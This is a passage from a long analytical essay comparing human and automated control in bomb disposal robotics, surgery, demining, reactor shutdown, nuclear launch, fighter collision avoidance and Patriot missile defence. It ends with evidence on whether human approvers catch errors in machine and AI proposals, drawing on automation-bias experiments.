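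Four of the missions were earlier runs in natural caves. The other 12 were a controlled comparison on an outdoor course in Brisbane, where three or four robots had 30 minutes to find 16 objects. In half of these missions, an operator could redirect or steer the robots at any time. In the other half, the operator brought them to the start and then let them explore on their own.

Robots with an active operator found 90 of the 96 objects, and robots alone found 81, two of them just after the time limit, according to the mission-by-mission lists. Most of the gap came from a single pair of missions, in which the researchers had added an obstacle that left only a narrow way through. The robots alone never properly explored the area beyond it and found 7 objects, while the robots with an operator found 14. In the last pair of missions both teams found all 16 objects, and the robots alone finished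 four minutes sooner.

Two safety incidents occurred in the missions with an active operator and three in the others. Robinson and colleagues calculate that this is a 34% lower rate per hour of robot operation, but five incidents are far too few to show that either arrangement was safer.

The operators' advantage had little to do with steering, since they used the joystick for only about two minutes per mission. For 70% of the time the robots were in "directed autonomy", where the operator assigns tasks or marks priority areas and the robots work out how to get there. In terms of the four functions, the person helped to choose the action, and the robots carried out nearly all of it.

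Even the autonomous missions involved people. The robots' recognition software raised many false alarms, so an operator checked every find in all the missions. Safety staff also followed each robot, ready to stop it. Only two operators took part, and each had done about 100 missions before. They always did their own mission first and then checked the robots' finds on the same course, so they already knew where many of the objects were.

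Current robots could probably drive themselves better than the robots in the 2016 and 2022 experiments did. One of the Australian operators said the robots' autonomy had improved significantly in the previous 6 to 12 months, and robots in the 2025 Dstl trials could open doors by themselves.

### When people take over

Operators can also make things worse by stepping in. One of the Australian operators recalled a cave run, separate from the controlled missions, in which they did not trust the autonomy and took over manually. "We caused the robots to roll over and damage hardware", the operator said. This is one person's memory, and the researchers did not measure how often this happened. But Robinson and colleagues also cite earlier research in which operators contributed to more than half of robot failures.

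Some takeovers had little to do with what the robot was doing. One operator admitted that trouble with the robots had put them in a worse mood than the day before, and that they wanted to intervene more often. The other mentioned "panic" as time ran out. However, an operator who watched a robot dog walk into grass and fall thought steering it away might have saved it, but was not sure.

After watching the autonomous missions, both operators said they trusted the robots more and would intervene less. One said the robots were "more capable than I gave them credit for", though less efficient than when a person could step in. Both operators had at least two years' experience with the system, yet they had underestimated it. They found this out only because the experiment stopped them from touching the controls, which would never happen on an ordinary mission.

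Experience may make people more patient with a robot. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) showed 27 people recordings of a simulated robot exploring four tunnels. In each tunnel, the robot got stuck at a place the researchers had chosen. Participants could intervene once by marking a point for the robot to drive to, which ended the recording. Because everyone saw the same recordings, the researchers could compare exactly when people lost patience.

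The 11 novices intervened significantly earlier than the 11 intermediate and 5 experienced users, who tended to wait until the robot was closer to failing. Novices reacted to obvious signs, such as the robot stopping near a wall. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the others knew the robot well enough to give it time to solve the problem itself.

The study had only five experienced users, and the researchers grouped people afterwards by what they said about their own backgrounds. The statistical analysis also appears to treat each person's four missions as if four different people had done them, which makes the result look more certain than it is. Waiting is also not always better, since another ten seconds is safe when a robot has stopped in a simulated tunnel but may not be when a robot arm is pulling on a wire. Still, the people who knew the robot best left it alone for longest, which is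 the opposite of what one would expect if experts tended to reject automation.

### Soldiers searching for explosives

The trial closest to bomb disposal took place at a US Army test site, where Idaho National Laboratory tried out software for finding mines and explosives. *CMMAD Usability Case Study in Support of Countermine and Hazard Sensing* (Walker and Gertman, 2010) describes how five soldiers and one expert in unexploded ordnance used the software over two weeks. Four of the six had spent at least a year in combat in Iraq. Their robots were a PackBot and a Talon, models that bomb disposal teams already used, fitted with extra computers and a movable arm carrying a sensor.

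The soldiers could steer with a game controller while software prevented collisions, or they could mark a target on a map and let the robot drive there. In one task, five soldiers inspected three suspicious spots along a road, such as a pile of tires or a hole covered with straw, and decided which contained explosives. They could use either method whenever they liked.

Four of the five soldiers preferred to steer by hand while searching, even when moving between the suspicious spots, and all five used the game controller for close inspection. On the way home, four of the five let the robot drive itself. The fifth later said he had forgotten about that option and wished he had used it.

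When the task was finding buried landmines, most of the three participants instead preferred to mark a target and let the system do the rest. The software scanned the ground, decided what was a mine, and set up a virtual wall to keep the robot from driving over it. Participants reported about half the mental workload of steering with the controller, and said they needed to step in only if something went wrong.

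Walker and Gertman argue that people wanted more physical control when the task required more thought. The soldiers wanted to drive the robot themselves when they had to interpret a sensor reading and decide where to look next, but they were happy to let the software drive when it interpreted the readings for them. This pattern fits the preferences of the Dutch police officers who liked a robot to drive itself back to the start, and it is hard to reconcile with a general dislike of automation. All the participants said they trusted the system and wanted the military to adopt it.

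That enthusiasm is somewhat less convincing because the laboratory that built the software also ran the trial. Walker and Gertman report preferences and workload, but not whether the soldiers found more explosives with one method than with the other. It is therefore unclear whether the soldiers steered by hand because it worked better or because it felt better.

### Aversion to algorithms

An experiment can separate those explanations only if everyone can see whether the machine is more accurate. Psychologists have used forecasting tasks for this. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) had people predict outcomes such as how well business students would do on their course. A statistical model made the same predictions, and participants then chose whether their pay would depend on the model's forecasts or on a person's.

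The model was more accurate than the people. Yet participants who had watched it make forecasts, and so had seen its mistakes, were less likely to choose it than those who had not, even if they had seen it outperform the human forecaster. They lost confidence in the model faster than in a person who made the same mistake.

A bomb disposal operator whose robot once spun in circles could react the same way and keep distrusting robots after the fault was gone. But Dietvorst and colleagues' participants had seen evidence that the model was better, which made their choice a mistake. Operators have no comparable evidence about software that disables bombs.

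In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), the same researchers found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts. The size of the allowed adjustment hardly mattered, and permission to change a forecast by a couple of percentile points was enough. Forecasts also became more accurate because more people used the model.

This suggests that operators will accept more automation if they can override it, which is encouraging for designers of variable autonomy. But if a tiny adjustment is enough to persuade people to accept automation, part of what they want is the feeling of being in charge. One of the space robotics professionals whom Smith and colleagues interviewed suspected that this was true of customers.

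But people do not always reject algorithms. In *Algorithm Appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) told some participants that advice on their estimates came from an algorithm and told others that it came from people. Members of the public gave the advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm. National security professionals gave algorithmic advice less weight than the public did, and their forecasts were less accurate as a result.

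This is the most direct experimental evidence that expertise can lead people to neglect a useful machine. But the professionals also gave little weight to advice from other people, so they may have been overconfident in their own judgement rather than especially hostile to algorithms.

The national security professionals knew the subject but had no experience of the algorithm, whereas Jiang and colleagues' experienced users knew the robot. An EOD technician who has steered robots for ten years is an expert on bombs and remote control, but may be a novice with autonomous software. If both findings hold for bomb disposal, that technician might intervene too soon at first and become more patient with practice, though nobody seems to have tested this.

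Forecasting also differs from bomb disposal in how much a single mistake matters. A forecaster makes many predictions and so gains by using whichever source is more accurate on average, but a bomb disposal operator may not get a second attempt if software fires a tool at the wrong moment.

### The missing test of the render-safe step

None of these experiments had software act on a device that could explode. The Idaho soldiers searched for real explosives, but their robots only took sensor readings. The experiment closest to the render-safe step is Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues' laboratory test of their approval system.

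The driving and search experiments are far from that step, as their scoring of mistakes shows. In the Birmingham maze, each collision added ten seconds to a person's score. On the Australian course, a missed object lost the team one point, and when one robot had to stop, the others went on searching. Those penalties are reasonable for driving and searching, where a team can usually recover from a mistake. With mistakes scored this way, autonomy often helped, and the best results usually came from a person and a machine sharing the work.

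The same experiments would have been too small to show that software was safe enough for the render-safe step, even if they had included it. If a robot disabled 12 test devices in a row without an error, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 22%, at the usual 95% confidence level. A dozen missions can show that robots search well, but they can't rule out an occasional failure that would kill someone.

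The Idaho trial offers one hint of how the work changes close to a bomb. The soldiers drove the robot with the joystick pushed all the way but moved the sensor arm in small, careful steps. One soldier asked the designers to slow the arm down, because at its current speed someone working on an explosive "could damage or create a dangerous situation".

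## How other dangerous professions divided the work

Danger alone doesn't explain why people stay at the controls. Nuclear reactors shut themselves down and airliners land themselves in fog, while surgeons steer their instruments by hand and deminers search ground that a machine has already churned up. Mistakes in any of these jobs can kill people. Comparing similarly dangerous jobs shows which other differences might explain whether a person or a machine does the work.

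### Landing in fog and operating on a patient

Airline pilots and surgeons both train for years, need a licence and are responsible for other people's lives. Yet pilots let a machine take over during landing, one of the riskiest parts of a flight. British engineers began developing automatic landing in 1945, and a Trident airliner made the first automatic touchdown with paying passengers in June 1965.

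The aircraft follows two radio beams from the runway, one for direction and one for the angle of descent. A radio altimeter measures its height, and close to the ground the autopilot raises the nose. The aircraft carries duplicate systems for the thickest fog, so it can still land if one fails. The last 100 feet take less than ten seconds. The pilots monitor the instruments and can abandon the landing and climb away, which usually uses only some extra time and fuel. British regulators wanted the system to cause no more than one fatal accident in ten million landings.

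Reaching that standard depends on the airport as well as the aircraft. In thick fog, controllers keep other aircraft clear of the radio beam that guides an automatic landing. Those precautions were not in force in November 2011, when a Singapore Airlines Boeing 777 landed automatically in Munich. Another airliner taking off disturbed the beam, and the 777 veered off the runway, though nobody was seriously hurt.

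A faulty sensor had worse consequences near Amsterdam in February 2009. A radio altimeter on a Turkish Airlines Boeing 737 read about ground level when the aircraft was still almost 2,000 feet up, so the automatic throttle cut the engines back as it would for touchdown. The crew reacted too late, and nine of the 135 people on board died.

Pilots still make most landings by hand, and they need the automatic system mainly when they can't see the runway well enough to land manually.

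Surgeons have kept much more control. In robotic surgery, the surgeon sits at a console and moves handles, and instruments inside the patient copy the movements. This is teleoperation, as in bomb disposal, and surgeons have performed millions of operations this way. They can usually pause to think, although a cut artery leaves them very little time.

A surgical robot called PROBOT operated autonomously on the prostate in 1991, according to *Occupancy Network-Guided Autonomous Robotic Partial Nephrectomy* (2026). Autonomous removal of soft-tissue tumours did not start until 2016, with rubber tumours in silicone pads. Before that paper, only three studies had removed a whole tumour mass, and none addressed how to track a tumour while the surrounding tissue stretched, came apart and blocked the view.

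In the best-known recent experiment, reported in July 2025, Kim and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University tested their system, SRT-H, on one stage of gallbladder removal, using eight organs taken from pigs. It clipped and cut the duct and the artery in 17 steps, and succeeded all eight times without human intervention. Eight successes are still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 31%, by the same calculation that gave 22% for twelve robot trials. The organs were also on a bench, so they did not bleed or move with breathing as they would in a patient.

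*In vivo feasibility study of humanoid robots in surgery* (2026) reports two gallbladder removals on live pigs, in which a senior surgeon controlled humanoid robots from a console. The pigs' breathing and slight drift in the robots' bases kept shifting the points around which the instruments had to pivot.

*From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (2026) went further and let a learned program operate on four live rabbits. The electrosurgical tool, which cuts and seals tissue with an electric current, was switched on, apparently for the first time in such a test. The program carried out the movements, but the surgeon placed the instruments, chose each phase of the operation by pressing a key, and could take back control at any moment. With the fourth rabbit, the robot's left arm was in an awkward position at the handover, and a safety limit stopped it before the program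 had touched any tissue.

No proven autonomous system for removing gallbladders exists yet, so surgeons can't have refused one. They have accepted automatic cutting in laser surgery for short sight. The surgeon measures the cornea beforehand, and a computer fires the pulses according to the surgeon's plan, removing a calculated amount of tissue. A tracker follows the eye, and the surgeon can stop the laser by releasing a pedal. A gallbladder, by contrast, is hidden among other organs, differs from patient to patient and changes shape when pulled.

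The danger to the patient or passenger therefore doesn't reliably predict whether a person or a machine does the work. A measured cornea and a runway with protected radio beams are both predictable, but soft tissue is much less so.

### Searching for mines after a machine has passed

Humanitarian deminers clear land so people can live on it and farm it again. They have used machines for decades, including flails, which beat the ground with chains to detonate or smash mines, and tillers, which grind through the soil. But people or trained dogs usually search the ground afterwards.

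Croatian law required a second clearance method after every demining machine, and the follow-up searches recorded what the machines had done to the mines. GICHD's *A Study of Mechanical Application in Demining* (2004) reports that of the 2,004 mines machines encountered there in 2002, they detonated 1,262 (63%), damaged 669 (33%) and left 73 (4%) untouched. All 73 were in places where the machine had only cut vegetation, but a damaged mine can still be dangerous if its fuse remains attached to some of the explosive.

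LMAC's *NMAS 09.50 Mechanical Demining* (2020), Lebanon's national standard, warns that machines designed to detonate mines rarely do so reliably. Where teams expect explosive hazards, it requires a follow-up search before anyone declares the land cleared. HMA Global SOPs' *Search & Clearance* (2018), a set of model procedures for demining organisations, says that reliable staff must conduct or oversee every stage.

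Some specialists think this caution goes too far. *Throwing Out Mines* (McLean, Sargisson and colleagues, 2006) reports that flails cleared almost 100% of mines in tests under good conditions, although some operators in the field reported only 50 to 60%. It attributes most of the gap to old mines with faulty detonators. These mines may look intact after flailing, and inspectors count them as missed because checking their firing mechanisms is slow and dangerous. On this view, flails clear land better than the field figures suggest, and using them only to prepare ground for other methods is a mistake.

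They found a different problem in their own experiment, however. They ran a flail over hundreds of unbreakable plastic dummy mines and measured where each one landed. Most stayed close to where they had been buried, but about 2% flew more than nine metres, and one landed 65 metres away. A live mine could land on ground the team had already searched.

GICHD also argued in 2004 that machines were underused. It blamed a shortage of good data and the reluctance of national authorities, adding that "the lack of precedents creates a lack of confidence." People searching by hand also missed mines, and these missed mines accounted for about 18% of the manual demining accidents in one database. Caution also meant that crews spent most of their time on safe ground. Explosive items occupied only about 2% of the 292 million square metres that 15 programmes had cleared, counting one square metre for each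 item.

The one exception to the general reluctance was the excavator. Deminers accepted it as the main clearance method because it removes all the soil down to a chosen depth, and nobody disputed that the remaining ground was clear to that depth. They had no need to hurry, so people can accept a machine even when they don't need its speed.

Armies under fire clear mines to a different standard. Baba Aissa (2026) reports in *30 km déminés en deux nuits* that ground robots of Ukraine's 3rd Army Corps cleared 30 kilometres in two nights in September 2026, work that would have taken two companies of military engineers about a week. Soldiers advancing through a minefield may accept some remaining risk in exchange for speed, but a family that will farm the land for years has much less reason to do so.

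New fuses are making the work more dangerous. Hewitson and Timtchenko (2026), in *Ukraine Rethinks Mine Clearance for a New Age*, describe fuses triggered by movement, magnetic fields or a programmable delay. Moving a device from a distance used to be a good test of whether it was safe, but a device with one of these fuses may pass the test and explode later. To make sure it is safe, someone may have to take it partly apart, which can set it off. Hewitson and Timtchenko see the greatest promise in machines that detect and identify a device before people approach.

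### Shutting down a reactor and launching a missile

Nuclear reactors and nuclear weapons can both cause catastrophes, but engineers automated emergency shutdown while governments kept people in charge of launching weapons.

Sensors continuously measure a reactor's power, pressure and temperature. Many designs have four sets of sensors and shut the reactor down when any two show a dangerous reading, so a single broken sensor can't cause or prevent a shutdown. In the most common type of reactor, the shutdown system cuts the current to the mechanisms that hold up the control rods. The rods then drop into the core and stop the chain reaction within seconds. Operators can also shut the reactor down themselves.

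US regulations require this automatic protection. A needless shutdown can cost a large plant about a million dollars' worth of electricity a day, but a damaged core costs far more. False activations have also become less common. The average American reactor had several unplanned shutdowns a year in the early 1980s and now has fewer than one.

Accidents have shown weaknesses in both people and machines. At Three Mile Island in 1979, the reactor shut down automatically within seconds and emergency pumps began adding water. Operators misread the situation and reduced the flow, and about half the core melted. At the Salem plant in New Jersey in February 1983, the automatic shutdown failed because two circuit breakers did not open. Operators noticed and shut the reactor down by hand within about half a minute.

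Shutdown is a safe response only if engineers have designed it to be. At Chernobyl in 1986, the operators pressed the emergency shutdown button, but the control rods had graphite sections that briefly increased the reaction as they entered the core. Most reactors do not have this flaw, so people can trust them to shut down automatically even when the alarm may be false.

Launching a nuclear missile on a false alarm would be a catastrophe. A national leader gives the order, and military crews verify it and carry it out. This is human execution, because no computer can suggest a launch and then fire the missiles once someone approves.

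The best-known example used to argue for keeping people in the process is from September 1983, when sunlight reflected off clouds caused a Soviet warning system to report five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, doubted the warning, partly because a real attack would probably involve more missiles. His job was to tell his superiors whether the warning was real, and he reported a false alarm. He had no power to launch anything, although MIT Sloan Management Review's *Justifying Human Involvement in the AI Decision-Making Loop* presents him as deciding whether to authorise retaliation.

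MIT Sloan Management Review warns against drawing too much from a single case, since nobody knows how often warning systems correctly gave no alarm or whether another officer would have believed the computer. But there were similar incidents in the United States. In November 1979, data from a training exercise appeared on live warning screens, and in June 1980 a faulty computer chip produced false reports of an attack. American officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found no missiles. The safeguard in those cases was comparing the warnings with independent evidence, and software could also have helped with that.

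A nuclear missile fired from one continent to another takes about 30 minutes to arrive, so a leader has less time than that to respond. According to David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand* (2009), Soviet planners considered a fully automatic system that would retaliate if their leaders were dead. They feared losing the chance to respond, but they did not want a computer to launch the missiles alone, so they built a system called Perimeter that left the final step to officers in a bunker.

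Several governments have since promised to keep people in control of nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France each did so in 2022, and the US promise also covered actions critical to informing the president's decision. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people, rather than AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. These are political promises that other countries can't easily check, and Russia did not join them. The promises also leave room for AI in warning and analysis, so a future leader could base the final decision on a mistaken AI assessment.

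### Pulling up a fighter and shooting down a missile

Fighter pilots sometimes fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground because they are disoriented, distracted or unconscious. The US Air Force lost 24 people in 34 such F-16 accidents between 1992 and 2004, according to DefenceTalk. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) reports that these crashes account for 75% of all F-16 pilot deaths.

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) takes control of an aircraft without the pilot's permission. It compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity, according to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*. The system waits until the last moment, and the pilot can override it. It doesn't require permission because the pilot may be unconscious. A student in Arizona blacked out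 during a training flight and regained consciousness as the system was pulling the aircraft up.

Pilots doubted the system at first because earlier warning systems had given many needless alarms, and a needless pull-up could ruin an attack or endanger another aircraft flying close by. The developers therefore gave it three goals in strict order: do no harm, do not get in the pilot's way, and prevent crashes. Waiting until the last moment serves the second goal, because a pilot who is awake and can see the ground will normally have pulled up already.

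In trials that finished in 2010, the system made 1,670 automatic pull-ups on 103 flights without a failure, according to Air Combat Command, which runs most of the US Air Force's fighter units. If those pull-ups were independent and representative of real emergencies, the true failure rate was probably below 0.2%. Many of them must have been similar to one another, so the real uncertainty is greater. The evidence is still far stronger than the evidence from the eight gallbladders or from the handful of robot trials in bomb disposal research.

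The Air Force began fitting Auto-GCAS to its F-16s in September 2014. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the system saved two pilots within four months of its introduction, while two others died in ground collisions that November and December, when the installation work was still at an early stage. The Air Force Research Laboratory's undated *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, and Lockheed Martin counts 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. The laboratory also claims it can prevent 98% of these crashes. Both organisations helped develop the system, and their counts of saves leave out any needless pull-ups. But the system was made for pilots who were about to hit the ground, for whom almost any intervention was an improvement.

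Patriot, a US Army system that shoots down missiles and aircraft, also has to act quickly. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot units made 11 engagements. Nine were successful attacks on Iraqi missiles, and the other two destroyed friendly aircraft (Hawley, 2007, *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*). Three aircrew died after the system misidentified a British Tornado as a missile that homes in on radar and an American F/A-18 as a ballistic missile.

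The error rate depends heavily on how it is calculated. Two errors in 11 engagements is a rate of 18%, which the Army considered unacceptable. But coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights, so Patriot shot down roughly one aircraft per 20,000 flights. Defense Science Board (2005), an expert panel advising the Pentagon, estimated that Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. When real targets are so rare, false alarms can make up a dangerous share of the objects that even a very accurate classifier identifies as threats.

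The panel found that Patriot's procedures were largely automatic and that crews had learned to trust the software. It thought this would make sense against a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq there were more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile. The equipment that identifies friendly aircraft performed very badly, and batteries often had poor information about what was happening around them. The panel recommended giving operators more control over major actions.

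The Army had reached a similar view earlier. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reported that a briefing recommended crews operate Patriot manually rather than on automatic. The briefing also urged the Army to avoid "autonomous fire units", a military term for batteries that have lost contact with their headquarters.

Hawley, who worked for the US Army Research Laboratory, traces the failures to decisions made years earlier. Tests had shown that Patriot could misclassify aircraft, but developers had not fully fixed the problem and trainers had not prepared crews for it. Patriot had also gradually become more automatic, until crews mainly supervised it, but their training still consisted largely of routine drills.

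The Patriot crew had about 60 seconds to decide whether the Tornado was a threat, according to The Times' *Tornado crew shot down after friend or foe system failed* (2004), so people had at least some part in its loss. Patriot is a better example of people relying on a wrong classification when they had little time and little other information than of a machine acting entirely alone.

Both Auto-GCAS and Patriot had to act quickly in situations where people could die. Auto-GCAS used the aircraft's own position and a stored map to detect that it was about to hit the ground, whereas Patriot had to identify a distant object. Patriot's false alarms were also more dangerous, because a needless missile launch can kill a friendly crew, while a needless pull-up is usually an annoyance.

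### Speed, predictability and false alarms

| Task | Who or what acts | Time available | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landing in fog | Autopilot, with pilots able to abandon the landing | Under 10 seconds for the last 100 feet | Target of at most one fatal accident in 10 million landings |
| Gallbladder surgery | Surgeon, often through a robot | Usually minutes or hours | Autonomous system completed one stage on 8 of 8 pig organs |
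| Humanitarian demining | Machine processes the ground, then people or dogs search it | Usually days or longer | In Croatia, machines detonated 63% of mines, damaged 33% and left 4% untouched |
| Reactor shutdown | Automatic system, with operators as a backup | Seconds | Fewer than one unplanned shutdown per US reactor per year |
| Nuclear launch | National leader and military crews | Minutes | No launch after the false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983 |
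| Avoiding the ground in a fighter | Auto-GCAS, with a pilot override | The last moment before a crash | 12 aircraft and 13 pilots saved |
| Missile defence in Iraq, 2003 | Patriot, largely automatic, with a supervising crew | About a minute for the Tornado | 9 successful engagements and 2 friendly aircraft destroyed |

Machines took over successfully where seconds mattered, the hazard was well defined, and false activations were rare or did little harm. Auto-GCAS and reactor shutdown fit this description closely. Automatic landing fits too, as long as the airport protects the radio beams and the sensors work.

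Speed seems to be the least important of these conditions. Leaders have only minutes to respond to a nuclear attack, yet governments have kept the decision with people. Deminers accepted excavators even though demining doesn't require action within seconds. Patriot had to act fast, but that did not make its classifications more reliable.

The effect of having a well-defined hazard is harder to separate from the effect of having false activations that are rare or have minor consequences, because the two conditions occur together in nearly all these cases. The seven main cases cover only about three of the eight possible combinations of the three yes-or-no conditions. It would help to add a machine that recognised a hazard very reliably but caused a disaster on the few occasions when it was wrong. Without such cases, nobody can tell how much each condition contributes.

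The cases are also a small and selective sample. They are well known because they went very well or very badly, and they exclude automatic systems that failed in testing and never entered service. Their outcomes are hard to compare because saved pilots, detonated mines and nuclear wars that did not happen can't be measured on a common scale. The cases disprove the claim that experts keep manual control whenever lives are at stake, but they can't establish a general law about when experts should give it up.

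Bomb disposal fits the pattern reasonably well. The render-safe step usually allows some time for thought, the device may be unfamiliar, and a wrong action can set it off. Military teams in Iraq and Afghanistan also accepted automation for a more clearly defined problem, using jammers that automatically blocked radio signals that could detonate a bomb. The jammers had to work immediately, and blocking a harmless signal usually did little damage.

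### Liability, status, regulation and cost

The same division of work could have arisen from concerns about liability, which have little to do with how well people or machines perform. A surgeon who follows normal practice has some protection in court, whereas a hospital that lets software make the cuts may not know who will be responsible for an injury. Liability may also help explain the adoption of Auto-GCAS, because American service members generally can't sue the government over injuries related to their service. But airlines and aircraft makers do face lawsuits, and they adopted automatic landing anyway, so the fear of being sued may slow automation but doesn't reliably prevent it.

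Professional status is harder to rule out as a reason experts keep manual control. Fighter pilots are proud of their skill, but Auto-GCAS acts for only a few seconds in an emergency and leaves the rest of the flying to them. Airline pilots still fly most landings themselves. A robot that removed gallbladders unaided would take over much more of a surgeon's work, and a robot that disabled bombs might take over as much of an EOD technician's. Carpenter's interviewees described robots as extensions of themselves, which fits this explanation. Experts may therefore accept automation more readily when it leaves their job largely intact, even if they give performance as the reason.

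Regulation affects practice, since American reactors must have automatic protection and demining teams in Croatia and Lebanon had to follow machines with another search. But regulators may be responding to the evidence. The Croatian rule looks sensible given that machines left a third of mines damaged but not detonated. It could still remain in place after it is no longer needed, because teams that always search again have little opportunity to show that a machine alone would have been enough. GICHD complained that there was no internationally agreed system for testing demining machines, and recommended using at least 800 test targets for each machine.

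Cost can encourage or discourage automation. Auto-GCAS was mainly new software for aircraft that already had suitable computers, and a study cited by Air Combat Command estimated that each dollar spent on it would save $65 in replacement aircraft. Most specialist demining machines cost more than $250,000 in 2004, and manufacturers had sold very few. Bomb disposal robots also sell in small numbers; the US order for T7s, for example, was for 34. A company that wanted to automate the render-safe step would have to pay for hundreds or thousands of realistic tests, and it might never recover the money from so few customers, even if bomb technicians were eager to buy the result.

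## Whether a person who only approves catches errors

In theory, approval is a stronger safeguard than human execution, because nobody checks the person who acts. Suppose a machine proposes a harmful action once in every 100 cases, and a person judging such cases unaided would miss one harmful action in ten. If the two kinds of mistake were unrelated, the person would approve a harmful action only once in 1,000 cases.

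The calculation fails if seeing the machine's proposal makes the person more likely to miss what is wrong with it. An approver is given the machine's answer and can permit it without working it out again. Someone who performs the task has to look at the object and choose each step, or nothing happens. Operators typically fail by doing the wrong thing, and approvers by not noticing a problem.

### Bainbridge's argument

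Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft cockpits, is the classic case against leaving people to supervise machines. In Bainbridge's account, engineers automate whatever they can specify and leave the rest to the operator, usually monitoring the machine and taking over when it fails.

People monitor badly when very little happens. Bainbridge, citing experiments by Norman Mackworth, wrote that even a highly motivated person can't effectively watch a display that rarely changes for more than about half an hour. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An automatic controller can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until nobody can correct it.

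Checking the machine's decisions is harder still. A company installs a computer because it decides better than the operator, then asks the operator to check its decisions. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task" because if the computer weighs more factors than a person can, and weighs them faster, the operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

Taking over requires skills that fade without use. An experienced operator moves a plant to a new setting with a few actions, while a novice overshoots and has to correct. After years of monitoring, the expert may have become a novice. The operator also needs to know what the plant has been doing. People who controlled plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but someone responding to an alarm has no time for that. Something has usually gone wrong when a person takes over,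 so the job is also harder than normal. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automatic systems, which rarely need a person, may require the most spending on operator training.

Bainbridge also knew of a plant where the operators switched the process to manual at night unless managers were present. They may have had a good reason, even if this looks like automation aversion, because running the plant by hand was the only way to keep the skill to do it.

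### Watching for rare failures

Mackworth's volunteers watched a pointer move around a blank dial in regular steps and pressed a key whenever it jumped twice as far. They missed about 15% of the double jumps in the first half hour and over a quarter after that. They still caught most of them, so Bainbridge exaggerated in calling such monitoring "humanly impossible".

People also get worse at detecting signals as the signals become rarer, according to the summary of this research in *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026). A better machine makes fewer dangerous proposals, so a reviewer may be less likely to catch each one.

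An experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) was closer to supervising a machine. People in a flight simulation steered and managed the fuel while an automated system monitored the engines for faults. After about 20 minutes, they were much worse at noticing the system's failures if its reliability had stayed constant than if it had varied. They noticed failures very efficiently when monitoring was their only task, so much of the difficulty came from competing work, which an employer can remove.

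### Accepting bad advice

An approver usually judges a specific proposal. Some of the best evidence on how well people do this comes from medicine, because researchers can plant errors in the advice doctors receive.

Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with the help of a supposed AI system. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, inexperienced radiologists classified 79.7% of the images correctly when the system's suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists scored 82.3% and 45.5%. Part of each gap probably arose because correct suggestions improved accuracy. Even so, the very experienced radiologists gave the wrong answer more than half the time after a wrong suggestion.

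Training people to be sceptical does not remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course that covered critical evaluation of AI output. They diagnosed six fictional patients and could consult GPT-4o. About 70% did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half the doctors, the researchers inserted mistakes into the AI's advice on three patients. Those doctors scored 73.3% on average for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the others. The adjusted difference was 14 points. If the whole difference came from the three altered cases, scores on those cases were about 28 points lower.

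Both experiments compared bad advice with good advice, so they don't show how the doctors would have done alone. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals that also measured their accuracy without AI. Correct advice helped them greatly, but wrong advice made them significantly less accurate than they were without AI. The review also reports that people defer more to AI when its answer is harder to check, and that the AI's explanations do not reliably help.

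In the medical experiment most like approving an AI agent's actions, Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care doctors 18 messages from patients, each with a reply drafted by AI, and planted errors in four of the replies, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. The doctors could edit the drafts before sending them. The medical reference service epocrates reports that 13 to 15 of the doctors failed to deal adequately with the errors. The doctors caught roughly a quarter to a third of the errors, and did about as well with missing information as with false statements, as *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) notes. If approvers caught errors at that rate, the machine in the opening example would carry out about seven harmful actions in 1,000 cases instead of one.

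Reading somebody else's finished work seems to be a poor way to find mistakes in it, whether a person or a machine produced it. In controlled trials, scientific peer reviewers found only a quarter to a third of the errors that researchers had planted in manuscripts, and training helped little, according to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026).

### Combining people with AI

Reviewers can also do harm by overruling a machine that was right. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) measured the net effect by pooling 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In more than 95% of the systems, the AI gave its input and a person made the final decision. That is close to approval, although the person could often choose a different answer, not just refuse.

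People working with AI did better than people working alone, by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g). But they did worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

The losses came from decision tasks, in which people chose from a fixed set of options (g = −0.27). Creation tasks, which had open-ended answers, showed a gain of 0.19, but this rested on only 34 results and could be due to chance. It mattered more who was better at the task. Where people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46. Where the AI was better, adding a person cost 0.54 relative to the AI alone. One team in the sample found both patterns with the same experimental design:

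| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

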